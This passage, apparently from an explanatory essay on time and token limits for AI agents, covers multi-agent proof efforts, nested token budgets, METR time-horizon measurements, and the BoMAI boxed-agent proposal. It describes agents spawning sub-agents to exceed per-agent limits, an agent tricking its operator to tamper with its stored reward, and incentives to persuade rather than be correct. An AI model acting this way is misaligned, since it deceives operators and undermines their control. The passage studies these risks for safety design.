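The same effort produced a solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes effort may have taken up to 176 times as many agent-hours, but it lasted less than twice as long, so a 100-hour time limit would have allowed both.

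Counting tokens gives a better idea of the scale. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and about 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion would cost $15 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. (OpenAI used a more capable internal model, whose running costs are not public.)

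A token limit on each agent wouldn't cap the total either. If an agent can start 20 others, and each of those can start 20 more, there can be 421 agents. With a limit of 500,000 tokens each, together they can use about 210 million. To prevent this, the sub-agents' tokens have to count towards the first agent's limit as well as their own. Inspect allows limits on tokens, turns and cost to be nested in this way.

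Even so, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours can't do everything that one agent could do in a century. Some tasks are hard to divide because each step depends on the result of the one before, as with the P-complete problems described earlier. OpenAI's agents could send messages within their group, and OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to others. An agent's ideas could therefore contribute to the final proof even after it had stopped.

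### More work under the same limit

How much an agent can do within a fixed limit also changes as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take humans. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a figure of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

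GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Suppose an agent works four times as fast as a person and has a time limit of two hours, which is enough time for a task that would take a person eight hours. If the agent's time horizon is two hours, it will probably fail that task, and a longer limit may not help. A newer model with a horizon of 40 hours that works at the same speed will probably succeed within the same two hours.

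METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

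Newer models can also be faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a set of office computer tasks at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. In a small trial reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

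The exact time horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its earlier set would take a person eight hours or more, and it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Human times in the new set are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely changed. Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

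METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measurements with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the companies' figures as about 16 and 9 minutes. In METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at tasks that require judgement.

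An agent will therefore probably finish less useful work in an hour than METR's figures suggest. But if the limit is meant to prevent harm, it is more cautious to base it on the tasks that agents do best, since a harmful act such as copying a database can require little judgement. An hour that was too short for last year's model to do something harmful may be enough for this year's, so, as with gas prices, whoever sets the limit has to measure again when the models change.

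### An agent that works in episodes

A time limit normally ends a run without changing what the agent is trying to achieve. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose a theoretical agent whose goals also end when its time is up. They want to prevent a very capable agent from seeking power over people to control its own rewards.

Their agent, BoMAI, is related to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, m, and in each episode the agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

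r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ,

where rⱼ is the reward at step j. Rewards in later episodes don't count. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for the remaining steps. A time limit also ensures that no episode lasts forever.

The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then, the agent has received all the rewards it was trying to maximise. Gaining money or power outside therefore can't increase its reward for that episode.

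This argument works only if the agent's beliefs about its rewards are right. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator gave. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen. An agent that believes its reward is the stored number might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change that number.

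To make the agent favour the harmless belief, they penalise models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, needing 10 extra units cuts a model's starting weight to about a thousandth, other things being equal. The idea is that modelling events outside the room as well as inside it takes extra memory. A model can save that memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, and an agent that believes such a model sees nothing to gain by interfering with the outside world.

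Cohen and colleagues prove that as β gets closer to 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. They also prove that it eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes. The proofs rely on several assumptions:

- The agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that gives the agent a reason to interfere outside needs more memory than the true model.
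- No information leaves the room during an episode, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption requires such a long list that nobody could run the agent. They offer some evidence for the second from programs that learn to play simple games and control simulated machines. Among the better programs, those for larger environments used more memory. This evidence is only loosely related to the assumption, which is about models of the whole world.

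The guarantee also applies only in the long run. The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes the agent needs to settle on harmless models, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular episode is safe. A smaller β may increase that number, because a wrong model that uses little memory then starts with a bigger advantage over the true one.

The operator also rewards answers that seem right, even if they are wrong. Cohen and colleagues accept that this gives the agent an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier answer. They don't regard deception by this agent as dangerous, since it has no goals outside the room. But an operator who leaves with a convincing but mistaken drug design could still cause harm.

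The sealed room would also rule out much of what people want from agents. BoMAI couldn't search the web, send an email or wait a month for the result of an experiment. An ordinary agent with a 15-minute limit can affect the outside world throughout its run, so the argument about the door doesn't apply to it. The argument also depends on the agent pursuing exactly the reward its designers specified, as does Melo and colleagues' penalty for long running times.
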